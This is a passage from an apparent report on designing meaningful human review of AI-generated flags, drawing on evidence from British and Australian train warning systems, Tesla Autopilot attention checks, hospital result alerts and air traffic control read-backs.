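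Auditors can combine several imperfect measures. One is the correction rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. The ICO's general guidance on AI suggests analysing how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and cannot show that they genuinely assessed them, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. Like an approval rate, though, a correction rate means little unless the auditor knows how many outputs were wrong.

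Asking the reviewer for a reason helps when the reason names a fact from the file, because a reason such as "income checked" would fit any claim. The time spent on a review can sometimes show that it wasn't done properly, as it did at Cigna, but can't prove that it was.

An independent expert can also re-examine a sample of closed cases. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, software records the diagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits them. Of these measures, only this kind of case review directly tests whether the decision was right, but it is expensive, and serious problems are rare. If 4 in every 200 claims are serious, a random sample of 50 flags would contain only one serious claim on average. The welfare office would learn more by sampling heavily from the claims where a mistake would do the most damage.

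Examining every item can also be a bad use of attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to find the mistakes in an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as concentrating on borderline cases. The study didn't measure how many errors each strategy caught, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, an official told to study all 200 flags equally might well study none of them properly.

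### A standard set by the stakes

The AI Act allows an organisation to treat some flags differently from others, because Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The welfare office could sort its flags by what would happen if the official dismissed a justified warning or stopped a valid claim.

| Kind of flag | Example | Step that needs evidence | What an auditor should find |
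|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Two records spell an employer's name differently, and the payment is the same either way | Delivery and action | A receipt from the official's queue, and a log of how the flag was closed |
| Costly but reversible | A payslip shows €300 a month more than the form | Noticing, for every flag; understanding, for a sample | What the screen showed, the decision, and a reason that mentions the conflicting figures; a colleague's re-examination of sampled cases |
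| Irreversible | The AI recommends stopping housing support for a claimant who faces eviction | Understanding, for every flag, before any action; then the action itself | The official's own account of what may be wrong and what could explain it; a second official's separate conclusion; confirmation of what the payment system did |

The office needs no evidence that anyone thought about a trivial flag, and it should consider not sending such flags to a person. It must not treat a flag as trivial if the flag could affect what a claimant receives. Otherwise, the office would be making significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement.

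For a reversible flag, the official must still examine the claim every time, but the office can accept lighter proof that they did. A specific reason suggests that the official noticed the conflict, and the sampled cases show whether officials generally understand such conflicts.

Reversing a mistake also depends on someone discovering it. A claimant whose payment wrongly stops will usually complain, but one who receives too much may not know. If the next check is a year away, an extra €300 a month becomes a debt of €3,600, which a household on benefits may struggle to repay. The office should therefore count an error as reversible only if it can find the error while it is still cheap to fix.

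The requirements for irreversible flags are adapted from the biometric rule. Two officials, working separately, must agree before the payment stops. Suppose each would wrongly endorse one in four of the AI's bad recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, both will endorse about one in sixteen. If the second official sees the first one's conclusion and goes along with it, the figure stays at one in four. DIN's draft standard has clauses on keeping reviewers independent and on technical measures that block the release of unreviewed results, but only for biometric systems. The welfare office could use both ideas by hiding the first official's answer from the second and blocking the payment change until both have answered.

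This takes less time than it might seem to. Suppose that 140 of the 200 daily flags are trivial, 50 are reversible and 10 are irreversible. If the official spends 15 seconds on each trivial flag, 4 minutes on each reversible one and 20 minutes on each irreversible one, the work takes 7 hours and 15 minutes, plus a little over 3 hours of a colleague's time for the second opinions. If the official divided the same day evenly, each flag would get about 2 minutes, which is too much for a misspelt name and far too little for a possible eviction.

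This works only if the flags are sorted correctly by importance. The AI's confidence is a bad basis for sorting, because a system that misjudges a claim may also misjudge how much the claim matters. Fixed facts, such as the size of the payment or whether it covers rent, are safer but will still miss some cases. A colleague should regularly check whether a sample of the flags sorted as trivial really are trivial.

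The office can keep these records without filming the official's eyes, which privacy and employment rules may restrict. It needs to write down beforehand what will count as a failed review. If the flagged decision is irreversible, a review could fail because the account is missing or was written after the payment stopped. A review of a reversible decision could fail because the reason given would fit any claim in the queue.

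## Requiring a button press or other single action

The easiest way to find out whether a flag reached anyone is to ask the reviewer to acknowledge it, for example by pressing a button. The welfare office could add an "I have seen this" button within days, and its log would then record a name and a time for every flag. An acknowledgement doesn't have to settle what happens next, unlike an approval click in a coding tool. Train drivers, car drivers and doctors have worked under such a requirement long enough for researchers to see how people adapt.

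### Britain's Automatic Warning System

British train drivers have to acknowledge a warning before most signals that are not green. *Automatic Warning System (AWS)*, a history of the equipment, traces the idea to 1906, when the Great Western Railway began sounding a siren in the cab as a train approached a signal at caution. The driver silenced the siren by lifting a handle, and around 1910 the company connected the system to the brakes. The government approved a national version, now called AWS, in 1956.

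AWS uses magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before the signal. As the train passes over them, equipment on board makes one of two sounds.

| Signal ahead | What it tells the driver | Sound in the cab | If the driver does not press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The line is clear | Bell or chime | The train carries on |
| Double yellow | The next signal may be yellow | Horn | The brakes stop the train |
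| Yellow | Be ready to stop at the next signal | Horn | The brakes stop the train |
| Red | Stop at this signal | Horn | The brakes stop the train |

The driver has 1.9 or 3 seconds to press the button, depending on the type of train, according to *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss at Didcot North junction* (2008), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Pressing it silences the horn and cancels the braking. It also changes a black disc on the driver's desk to a pattern of black and yellow segments, known as the sunflower, which reminds drivers that they have acknowledged a warning and are now fully responsible for controlling the train.

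This protects a train whose driver has collapsed or fallen asleep, because the train stops if nobody presses the button. It protects far less against a driver who presses without thinking, because after the press AWS does nothing more about that signal, even if it is red.

McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, quote one writer on a 1930s forerunner of AWS: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning."

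### How cancelling becomes automatic

McLeod and colleagues surveyed 277 drivers for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, and 155 (56%) said they had at some point cancelled an AWS warning "automatically". Most of them said it had happened a few times, and about 2% said it happened daily. The true figures may well be higher, since drivers who cancel a warning without noticing are unlikely to remember it.

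The researchers also had data from a train's onboard recorder. The horn sounded 11 times, and seven of those times the driver was already pressing the button before it started, probably because the driver had seen the magnet on the track. The other four times, the driver took an average of 0.6 seconds to press it. These data come from one driver on one day, so they are weak evidence of how common the habit is, but they show how little a press can involve. At 0.6 seconds each, the welfare official could acknowledge all 200 of the day's flags in two minutes, and the record would show that every flag had been acknowledged.

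Drivers fall into this habit partly because pressing the button is often all they need to do. According to McLeod and colleagues, the train accelerated after five of the 11 warnings, and this was mostly appropriate. A driver on a busy line can follow another train for miles under double yellow signals, cancelling the horn each time without needing to brake because the train is already going slowly enough.

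The horn also has too many meanings. Railways extended AWS from signals to speed restrictions and some level crossings, using the same horn and sunflower for all of them. In the survey, 16% of drivers said they had been unsure what a warning meant, and about a third of the places where this happened involved these added uses.

One of the 20 scenarios that McLeod and colleagues analysed shows how this can lead a driver past a red signal. A horn warns of a drop in the speed limit, but trains on that stretch never get fast enough for the drop to matter, so drivers cancel the warning and carry on. One day the signal just before that warning is at caution. The driver cancels both warnings, and the sunflower could now refer to either. If the driver takes it to mean the speed limit, as on every other day, the train will be going too fast to stop at the next signal, which is red.

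Human-factors researchers call it a mode error when a driver presses the right button but misjudges the train's situation. In British incident records from 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of passing a red signal was failing to respond to an earlier caution signal.

Drivers nevertheless thought well of AWS and told the researchers that the network would be less safe if the horn covered only signals. They may be right, because a warning that people sometimes cancel by habit can still prevent some mistakes. McLeod and colleagues concluded that the extended uses add risk, but they did not try to measure how many mistakes AWS prevents.

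### Drivers who pressed the button and passed a red signal

The worst case happened at Ladbroke Grove in west London on 5 October 1999. Stanton and Walker, in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, reconstruct the journey from the train's recorder. A commuter train leaving Paddington station approached a double yellow signal, then a yellow, then a red. A warning horn sounded before each signal, and each time the driver pressed a button to cancel it. About two seconds after the third press, the train accelerated past the red signal. It hit a high-speed train at a combined speed of 130 mph, and 31 people died, including both drivers.

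Nobody could ask the driver to explain his actions, and the public inquiry could not fully explain them, though it had no doubt that he believed the signal allowed him to proceed. Stanton and Walker think he probably attributed the last horn to something other than the signal, which would fit the two speed-restriction signs nearby. They also suggest that he forgot the earlier caution and wrongly believed he had set a separate reminder device. These accounts of his thinking are reconstructions, but the three presses are on record.

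The driver at Didcot in August 2007 survived, so RAIB could interview him. He was driving an express at about 70 mph when two horns sounded six seconds apart. The first was for a temporary speed restriction on a route his train was not taking, and the second was for a yellow signal. He acknowledged the yellow signal warning in less than a second but did not slow down.

He had seen earlier that the signal was yellow, but he probably expected it to clear as he approached, because it usually did. RAIB thought it most likely that he had lost focus, cancelled the warnings "by force of habit", and heard nothing that contradicted his expectation. The horn would have sounded the same if the signal had already changed to double yellow. The train passed the next signal at red and reached the junction beyond 13 seconds after another passenger train had cleared it.

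This driver was experienced and knew the rules. He had qualified in 1972, had never before passed a red signal without permission, and had scored 109 out of 120 in his last rules exam. His company had also given drivers a booklet warning that repeated cancelling can lead to "semi-automated responses".

A second system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), applied the brakes before the red signal. TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, without waiting for the driver to respond. After the railway installed it widely between 2001 and 2004, the number of red signals passed fell by only 22%, but the estimated risk from them fell by 86%. RAIB credits TPWS with much of the improvement, along with better trains and better management of drivers.

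The same thing can still happen on a railway that has only the older kind of warning. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025) describes a Brisbane suburban train in May 2023 whose driver had about 25 years' experience. Over the previous few stations, in heavy traffic, the driver had acknowledged 20 alarms for caution or stop signals, and had also pressed the button for one of three all-clear alerts, which need no response.

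Shortly after leaving Fortitude Valley station, the driver had a sneezing fit. The alarm for a red signal sounded while the train was travelling at 50 km/h, though the company's rules set a maximum of 20 km/h at that point. The driver promptly pressed the button, which cancelled the automatic braking, but later could not remember doing so. The driver noticed that the signal was red and began to brake three seconds after the alarm. The train stopped about 64 metres past the signal and 296 metres behind another train, and nobody was hurt.

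The ATSB found that the sneezing and the long run of alarms both probably contributed. The driver tested positive for COVID-19 about 12 hours later, so habit is only part of the explanation. The ATSB also blamed the design, because the alarm was identical for red and yellow signals. It had made the same criticism after a near collision in 2018. In response, the operator, Queensland Rail, made the alarm for all restrictive signals louder and the all-clear quieter, which did not distinguish red from yellow.

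The ATSB closed the issue in 2025 as "not addressed", because modifying the equipment would be very difficult and a replacement that can brake automatically is coming. The state's transport department expects that installing the replacement everywhere will take decades. For now, Queensland Rail relies partly on a rule that drivers say aloud the colour of a restrictive signal and how they intend to respond. Its own investigation found that the driver had not done this when approaching the signal in this incident.

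British Railways' Southern Region tried a better button between Southampton and Bournemouth in the late 1960s. According to *Automatic Warning System (AWS)*, the region's managers worried that drivers on its crowded lines would come to cancel warnings by reflex. The trial system displayed the colour of the next signal in the cab, and for anything but green, the driver had to press the button that matched the colour. Pressing the wrong one applied the brakes. A driver could no longer answer every warning with the same movement, though matching a colour doesn't prove that the driver intends to slow down. Development ended in 1975, when the British Railways Board told the region to install the standard system. The history reports no figures on how well the trial worked.

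The welfare office's "I have seen this" button would have the same weakness as the standard system, because the official would press it for both the 196 harmless flags and the 4 serious ones. The office can't give the four serious flags their own alarm, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are. But it can give a distinct appearance and a separate button to flags where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those on payments that cover rent.

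### Nudging the steering wheel

Some cars can steer themselves within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Many of these cars check on the driver by requiring a small physical action. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied how people respond to this requirement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used such a system while each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

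Tesla's system, Autopilot, judged attention by a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it went through the following stages until the driver responded:

1. The screen showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel, and a flashing blue light.
2. The icon turned red, the light flashed faster and the car beeped once.
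3. The car beeped twice.
4. The car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and refused to turn Autopilot back on for the rest of the trip.

A driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel, turning a small dial on it or pressing the stalk beside it.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage, after three seconds on average. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of these first reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The fall is less certain than the rise because there were so few escalations. Its statistical margin runs from a 23% to an 83% drop.

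Video from inside the cars showed that, around first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week one to week four. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. An auditor with only the warning log would not see this and would probably conclude that the drivers were becoming more responsive, which in one sense they were. They had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and how little input the sensor required. In 126 cases they moved the wheel with something other than their hands, such as a knee.

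IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that if you teach people that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do."

The sensor also triggered false warnings. Where the video was clear enough to tell, about half of the first-stage warnings went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough to register. An attentive driver who gets such a warning has to nudge the wheel for no useful reason, and may come to treat the nudge as a chore.

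The sample was small, with 14 volunteers, 12 of them men, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot locked a driver out. Tesla also updated its software during the study. The researchers did not measure crashes, so it is unclear how the changes in drivers' behavior affected safety. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, but if short lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may not help much. Mueller and colleagues find the results somewhat encouraging, because people who learn a system's limits so quickly could also learn better habits from a system that required the right behavior.

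Regulators and safety raters have been moving towards checking where drivers look. The EU's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, requires all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers from 7 July 2026. The insurers' institute introduced ratings of partial automation in 2024, and a car earns a good score only if it monitors both the driver's gaze and their hands and backs its warnings with an emergency procedure. Cameras are harder to fool than steering-wheel sensors, which a driver can satisfy with a knee, but Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking.

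### Opened alerts in a hospital

A warning system in a train or car can at least check whether the vehicle slowed down. Doctors who receive an alert about a worrying scan have weeks to act on it, and the alert system may be unable to detect whether they did. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) reviewed records to find out whether doctors had acted on such alerts.

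The study covered a US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centre in Houston and its five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008. Radiologists marked 1,196 of 123,638 X-rays and other scans as needing action, and each of these produced an electronic alert. An alert counted as "acknowledged" if at least one of the clinicians who received it clicked to open it within two weeks. Clinicians did not have to confirm that they had understood the result or say what they would do.

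Reviewers then looked for any response within four weeks, such as a call to the patient or a further test, without knowing which alerts had been opened. If they found none, the researchers phoned the clinician to check for an unrecorded response.

| | Alerts | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 979 | 71 (7.3%) |
| Not acknowledged | 217 (18.1% of all alerts) | 21 (9.7%) |

The gap between 7.3% and 9.7% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), though opening an alert may still make a difference. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from opened alerts doing about 2 percentage points worse to nearly 7 points better. Even if the gap is real, 71 of the 92 failures, more than three-quarters, involved an alert that someone had opened.

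The odds of timely follow-up were 12 to 1 across all the alerts (1,104 to 92) and 12.8 to 1 for acknowledged alerts. So learning that a clinician had opened an alert would give an auditor almost no more reason to believe that the patient got timely follow-up.

Of the 92 patients without timely follow-up, 26 later received a new diagnosis because of the finding, and 11 of those diagnoses were cancer. Half of the 92 scans were chest X-rays.

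A missing acknowledgement was also poor evidence that a result had been overlooked. Trainee doctors left 49% of their alerts unopened, partly because they worked in these clinics for only half a day to a day every two weeks. The researchers looked at 74 unopened trainee alerts where the patient did get a response. In 34 of them, the trainee had acted on the result anyway, for example after seeing the report in the patient's record. A different clinician had dealt with the other 40.

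Two other safeguards are more useful for designing a review step. When someone other than the patient's regular doctor ordered the scan, the system alerted both of them. The second safeguard was for the radiologist to tell a clinician about the result directly, in a call or conversation.

| How the alert went out | Alerts | Never opened | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| To one clinician | 589 | 12% | 6.6% |
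| To two clinicians | 607 | 24% | 8.7% |
| Electronically only | 745 | 18% | 11.3% |
| Electronically, and the radiologist also spoke to a clinician | 206 | 17% | 1.5% |

(The last two rows leave out patients whom the hospital admitted after the alert.)

Alerts sent to two people were twice as likely to go unopened as alerts sent to one, even though only one of the two had to open them. After adjusting for other differences, Singh and colleagues found that the odds of missed follow-up were also about twice as high with two recipients. Each clinician may have assumed that the other would handle it. Seven of the clinicians the researchers phoned volunteered that someone else was responsible. Cases with two recipients involved trainees, specialists and stand-ins, which could still explain part of the difference.

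When radiologists spoke to a clinician, 1.5% of patients missed follow-up, compared with 11.3% when they didn't, but there was no visible difference in whether anyone opened the alert. Radiologists were required to make direct contact only when a result was life-threatening or needed an emergency response, so urgency probably explains much of the benefit. Still, an auditor who relied on acknowledgements would have seen no difference between the two groups.

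The Houston system also removed an alert from the list once a clinician opened it, a flaw that is easy to repeat in an AI review queue. A doctor who opened an alert between patients, meaning to deal with it later, lost the reminder. Singh and colleagues proposed that alerts stay on the screen until the clinician signs a statement of what they have done.

A compulsory click improves the record of acknowledgement more reliably than it improves care. The Australian emergency department where doctors had documented only 70.6% of radiology results later introduced an electronic system that required them to click a button for every report. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* reports that they acknowledged all 1,423 results in the month studied after the change. The hospital had also set aside daily sessions for senior doctors to do this. Acknowledging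 every result may have helped patients, because an independent panel had judged 54 unacknowledged results from before the change to be clinically significant. But the researchers did not measure whether care improved, and they cite a suggestion that doctors should instead choose a follow-up action from a list.

### What a press is good for

A press can show that someone was there and able to respond, as long as only a person looking at the flag can produce it. The train driver who pressed before the horn sounded was not responding to it. The welfare office's software should therefore ignore any press made before the flag is fully on the screen, and not let one press acknowledge a whole batch. If colleagues can open each other's queues, the log must also record which of them pressed.

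A press can also show that the flag reached someone. This check is often most useful when nobody presses the button, because the office can still act. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a hospital where the operator contacts the senior emergency doctor if nobody acknowledges an important scan result within 60 minutes. Since the Houston trainees often acted on results without opening the alert, a missing press is better treated as a reason to call than as proof of neglect.

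Finally, a press can settle who is responsible for a flag if the flag goes to one named official who knows that pressing means accepting the case. A second person should take over only if that official is away or does not respond. Otherwise, as in Houston, two recipients may each have a reason to leave the alert to the other.

Accepting responsibility should not remove the existing protection. On the railways, a single press both registers that the driver is in charge and cancels the brakes, so an absent-minded press removes the safeguard just when it is needed. In the welfare office, pressing "received" could assign the claim to the official but leave the flag open and any disputed change to the payment on hold until the official records a decision. The hold needs a time limit and a colleague who takes over when it runs out, because a claimant who needs the money for rent can't wait indefinitely.

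For a trivial flag, such as two spellings of an employer's name, the button press is enough. It can also be enough where a separate safeguard will catch a mistake in time, as TPWS does for many trains, provided the safeguard is tested. The Didcot train passed its red signal at 53 mph with the emergency brakes on and still ended up across the junction, because its brakes were weaker than the designers of TPWS had assumed.

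## Having the reviewer repeat the message back

Anyone can press an acknowledgement button without knowing what the message was about, but it is harder to repeat a message without having taken it in. Air traffic control relies on this. Controllers give pilots instructions by radio, and pilots repeat the important parts, which is called a read-back. The controller then compares the read-back with the instruction.

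The exchange contains two checks, one by each person. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet because another aircraft is crossing above at 12,000. The pilot mishears and reads back 13,000. If the controller notices, they repeat the correct altitude and the pilot reads it back again, which takes only a few seconds. If the controller doesn't notice, the pilot climbs towards the other aircraft. The controller's failure to notice is called a hear-back error, and it can leave the pilot more confident than before, because the pilot takes the controller's silence as confirmation.

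*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) includes a controller's report of a very similar case. In heavy traffic, with a trainee at work, the controllers told an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn after passing 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 feet and a turn at 2,000. The controllers caught the wrong turn height but missed the wrong altitude in the same readback.

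A read-back also gives controllers a chance to catch their own mistakes. One controller gave a pilot a heading of 200 degrees when the right one was 050. If the pilot repeats such a mistake accurately, it goes uncorrected unless the controller notices it in the read-back. Cardosi and colleagues found 407 communication errors in 386 voluntary safety reports. Of these errors, 18% were of this general kind, 47% were wrong read-backs that the controller did not correct, and 25% were cases where the pilot had not read the instruction back. People mostly report errors that had consequences, so these shares don't indicate how common each error is in ordinary traffic.

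### How often controllers miss a wrong read-back

Recordings of ordinary traffic are better for that. In a 1990s study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a former controller and two pilots analysed 48 hours of radio traffic from ten airport towers. Controllers sent 8,444 substantive messages, and pilots made 19 errors reading them back. The controllers missed seven of the 19 errors, or 37%.

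Other studies in the series also found errors in 1% of messages or fewer. According to Cardosi and colleagues, controllers corrected 89% of wrong read-backs from aircraft en route between airports, 63% in the tower, 60% in the airspace around airports and 50% from aircraft taxiing on the ground. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) summarises the tower and ground results as about 40% uncorrected.

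The results of a later study look far worse. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 52 hours of recordings from five of the busiest US facilities that guide aircraft towards and away from airports. About 6% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers left 665 of the 723 errors (92%) uncorrected.

The sixfold rise in the error rate over a decade probably came from differences in method rather than from pilots becoming more careless. Prinzo and colleagues scored read-backs against the FAA's official phraseology, so they counted it as an error when a pilot repeated a heading as "two one zero" without the word "heading". Almost two-thirds of the errors were omissions like this. When the researchers accepted some shortened numbers and ignored some missing words, the error rate fell to 1.3%, close to the earlier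 figure. They also sampled only busy periods, while the earlier research included moderate ones.

Controllers treated these errors very differently.

| What was wrong with the read-back | Errors | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot left something out | 461 | 2% |
| The pilot replaced one thing with another | 243 | 19% |
| of which, a wrong number | 128 | 30% |
| The pilot swapped the order of two things | 19 | 21% |

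Controllers are sometimes using good judgement when they let an imperfect read-back pass. They can see on radar where the aircraft goes, and correcting every slip would clog the frequency. Prinzo and colleagues report that people sitting beside controllers often hear them whisper "close enough" after such a read-back.

But strict scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. An error rate of 1.3% would mean roughly 145 faulty read-backs. Even if all 58 corrections controllers made were to these, they would have left about 60% uncorrected, compared with 40% at the same kind of facility in the 1990s. Controllers also failed to correct most of the wrong numbers, which are harder to excuse than missing words.

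A missing word can also hide a misunderstanding. In one report that Cardosi and colleagues quote, a controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller thought both numbers were headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended too close to other traffic.

Very few uncorrected errors end this badly. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 hear-back errors. This rough figure assumes one read-back error an hour on every tower frequency in the country. Most pilots who misspeak probably still do the right thing, and radar or a second look catches many who don't. A welfare office that adopted read-back would not automatically have a second safeguard like that.

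### Long messages and expected answers

Pilots have to hold an instruction in memory while they repeat it, so longer instructions should cause more errors. Prinzo and colleagues counted the topics in each message, such as heading, altitude and speed, and found that pilots made more errors when repeating messages with more topics.

| Topics in the message | Read-backs with an error |
|---|---|
| One | 3.8% |
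| Two | 6.1% |
| Three | 8.5% |
| Four | 25.7% |

The effect of message length appeared only for aircraft approaching an airport, when pilots are busiest. In the towers that the FAA studied, length made little difference, and pilots made no errors in reading back the longest messages. That study found only 19 errors, so it could easily have missed an effect. But the FAA's explanation is also plausible, because much of what a tower tells a pilot is routine, and a pilot who knows what is coming has less to remember.

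Speaking speed also matters. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, a controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. Pilots made an error or asked for a repeat 5% of the time at 156 words per minute and 12% of the time at 210.

A drawback of knowing what is coming is that people hear what they expect to hear. One tower controller told a pilot to change runway and land on 16 left, pausing before and after the words "change runway". The pilot had been expecting 16 right and read back 16 right. Experience doesn't prevent this. A pilot with 27 years of flying said in a report to the reporting system that it was becoming easier to hear things in an instruction that were not there.

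Controllers have the same problem when they listen to read-backs. Going by the 1990s studies, more than 99% of the read-backs they hear are correct, so they expect the next one to be correct too. They are often planning their next instruction while the pilot is speaking. The FAA study concluded that it was unrealistic to expect controllers to catch every error, and that telling people to "pay attention" would not help.

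Some pilots make the problem worse by reading back their best guess when they are unsure what they heard, assuming that the controller will object if it is wrong. Cardosi and colleagues warn pilots never to do this. If the pilot and the controller each rely on the other to catch mistakes, a wrong guess can get past both of them.

The welfare official is in a similar position, since 196 of the day's 200 flags have a harmless explanation. After seeing dozens of payslips that differ from the form because of holiday pay, the official may read the next flag as another such case, whatever it contains. A restatement would expose the mistake only if it were checked carefully against the flag.

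### Telephoned results in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed read-back for test results that need urgent action. Laboratory staff telephone these critical results to a doctor or nurse, who can easily mishear a number or a name. In 2003, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, made it a national safety goal for anyone who takes a critical result or an order by telephone to read it back.

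Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*. Laboratory staff asked the people they called to repeat the message. They found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) and corrected them during the calls.

That is a useful result for a few seconds' work, but it doesn't show that read-back catches every error. The researchers found the errors by listening to the read-backs, so the 29 exclude any wrong read-back that the laboratory worker failed to notice. The aviation studies avoid this problem because someone else compared the recordings afterwards. The hospital figure is best taken as a minimum for how often people mishear a telephoned result.

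Read-back also can't help if the message goes to the wrong person. *Frequency and Clinical Importance of Pages Sent to the Wrong Physician* (Wong and colleagues, 2009) found that 14% of pager messages at two teaching hospitals went to the wrong doctor. That doctor could repeat a result perfectly while the patient's own doctor knew nothing about it. Pilots guard against this by including their call sign, which identifies their flight, in the read-back. Even so, Prinzo and colleagues found four cases in which a pilot accepted an instruction meant for another aircraft.

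Conversation may have benefits beyond repetition. A doctor on the telephone can ask what a result means, and the caller can hear hesitation. This may partly explain why fewer patients in the Houston study missed follow-up when a radiologist had also spoken to a clinician.

### Software that checks read-backs

Since controllers miss errors, several groups have built software to listen alongside them. Chen and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE, designed a monitor that works in four steps:

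1. Speech recognition turns the controller's instruction and the pilot's reply into text.
2. The software uses the aircraft's call sign to pair each reply with its instruction.
3. It extracts the meaning of both, such as "hold short" and the runway number, and compares them.
4. If they differ and the controller doesn't correct the pilot within a set time, it sounds an alert and displays the difference.

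The comparison is hard because a good read-back is rarely an exact copy. In 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport, pilots regularly changed the order of an instruction or left out whether a turn was to the left or right. Controllers accepted this, and required a correction in only three exchanges. A monitor that required identical words would therefore constantly raise false alarms, so it has to allow some variation, but not so much that it misses the errors that matter.

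The researchers tried a simplified version on a single instruction, "hold short", which means to stop before entering a runway. The software flagged 19 of 21 incomplete or missing read-backs, but also 18 of 199 correct ones. It misrecognised about a third of the pilots' words overall, but was much more accurate on the key phrases.

The European project HAAWAII built a similar assistant using recordings from British and Icelandic air traffic control. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023) reported results for a version trained mostly on synthetic examples. The project also developed another method, and CORDIS, the European Commission's record of the research it funds, lists a much higher detection rate as the main result.

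| Monitor | Faulty read-backs caught | Correct read-backs wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, one instruction | 19 of 21 (90%) | 18 of 199 (9%) | 49% |
| HAAWAII, learned from examples | 37 of 87 (43%) | 133 of 2,200 (6%) | 78% |
| HAAWAII, main result | 82% | Not stated | 67% |

In the last column, the project uses "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that were false, not the share of correct read-backs that set off an alert. The distinction matters when errors are rare. If 10 in 1,000 read-backs are faulty, as in the 1990s studies, a monitor with the rates MITRE measured would catch nine of them and raise about 90 false alerts, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. The monitor's alerts are also AI flags, and controllers who hear that many false ones would have good reason to start ignoring them.

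Language models cope better with varied wording. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a small classifier and tested the system on 1,140 exchanges from Chinese air traffic control. The system classified each exchange as a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard read-back, or as not a read-back at all, and was right 91% of the time.

SCOPE also produced a proper correction for 96.6% of the faulty read-backs. It builds the correction by rearranging the controller's own instruction, so this figure mostly measures how often it detected an error. The researchers created the faulty read-backs by altering real, correct ones, and trained controllers transcribed the recordings. On a live frequency, errors would be less regular, and the system would have to handle speech recognition mistakes. Nearly half of the test read-backs were faulty, so the results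 can't show how many alerts would be false in normal traffic.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested language models on 1,000 constructed read-backs, 700 of which contained errors. Without special training or detailed instructions, the models judged between 71% and 79% correctly, only one to nine points above the 70% that a program would score by calling every read-back wrong. Training on similar examples raised the best score to 94.6%. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better.

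The models still missed some errors, and they spotted wrong numbers more easily than missing conditions. "Climb to 35,000 feet" and "climb to 35,000 feet after passing RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who obeys the shorter one may climb too soon. Models also underestimated how dangerous some errors were. One model without special training rated 46% of all read-backs as less serious than they were, and the specially trained models did so for 6% to 8%.

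### Restating an AI flag

None of these studies involved a reviewer restating an AI flag, so the following extrapolates from aviation and medicine. The two checks apply fairly directly, with the AI system as the sender and the welfare official as the receiver.

An AI might flag a claim because the payslip shows €1,500 a month and the form shows €1,200. Before deciding, the official types a short restatement, such as "The payslip is €300 higher than the form, so we may be paying her too much, unless the extra was a one-off bonus." Software compares the restatement with the flag and the file, and unlocks the decision if it matches both.

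| What the official restates | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose claim it is | The case number | Ordinary software, by exact match |
| Which facts conflict | €1,500 on the payslip, €1,200 on the form | Ordinary software, against the original records |
| What may be wrong | The office may be paying too much | A language model or a colleague |
| Any condition | Only if the extra €300 is regular pay | A language model or a colleague, looking specifically for omissions |

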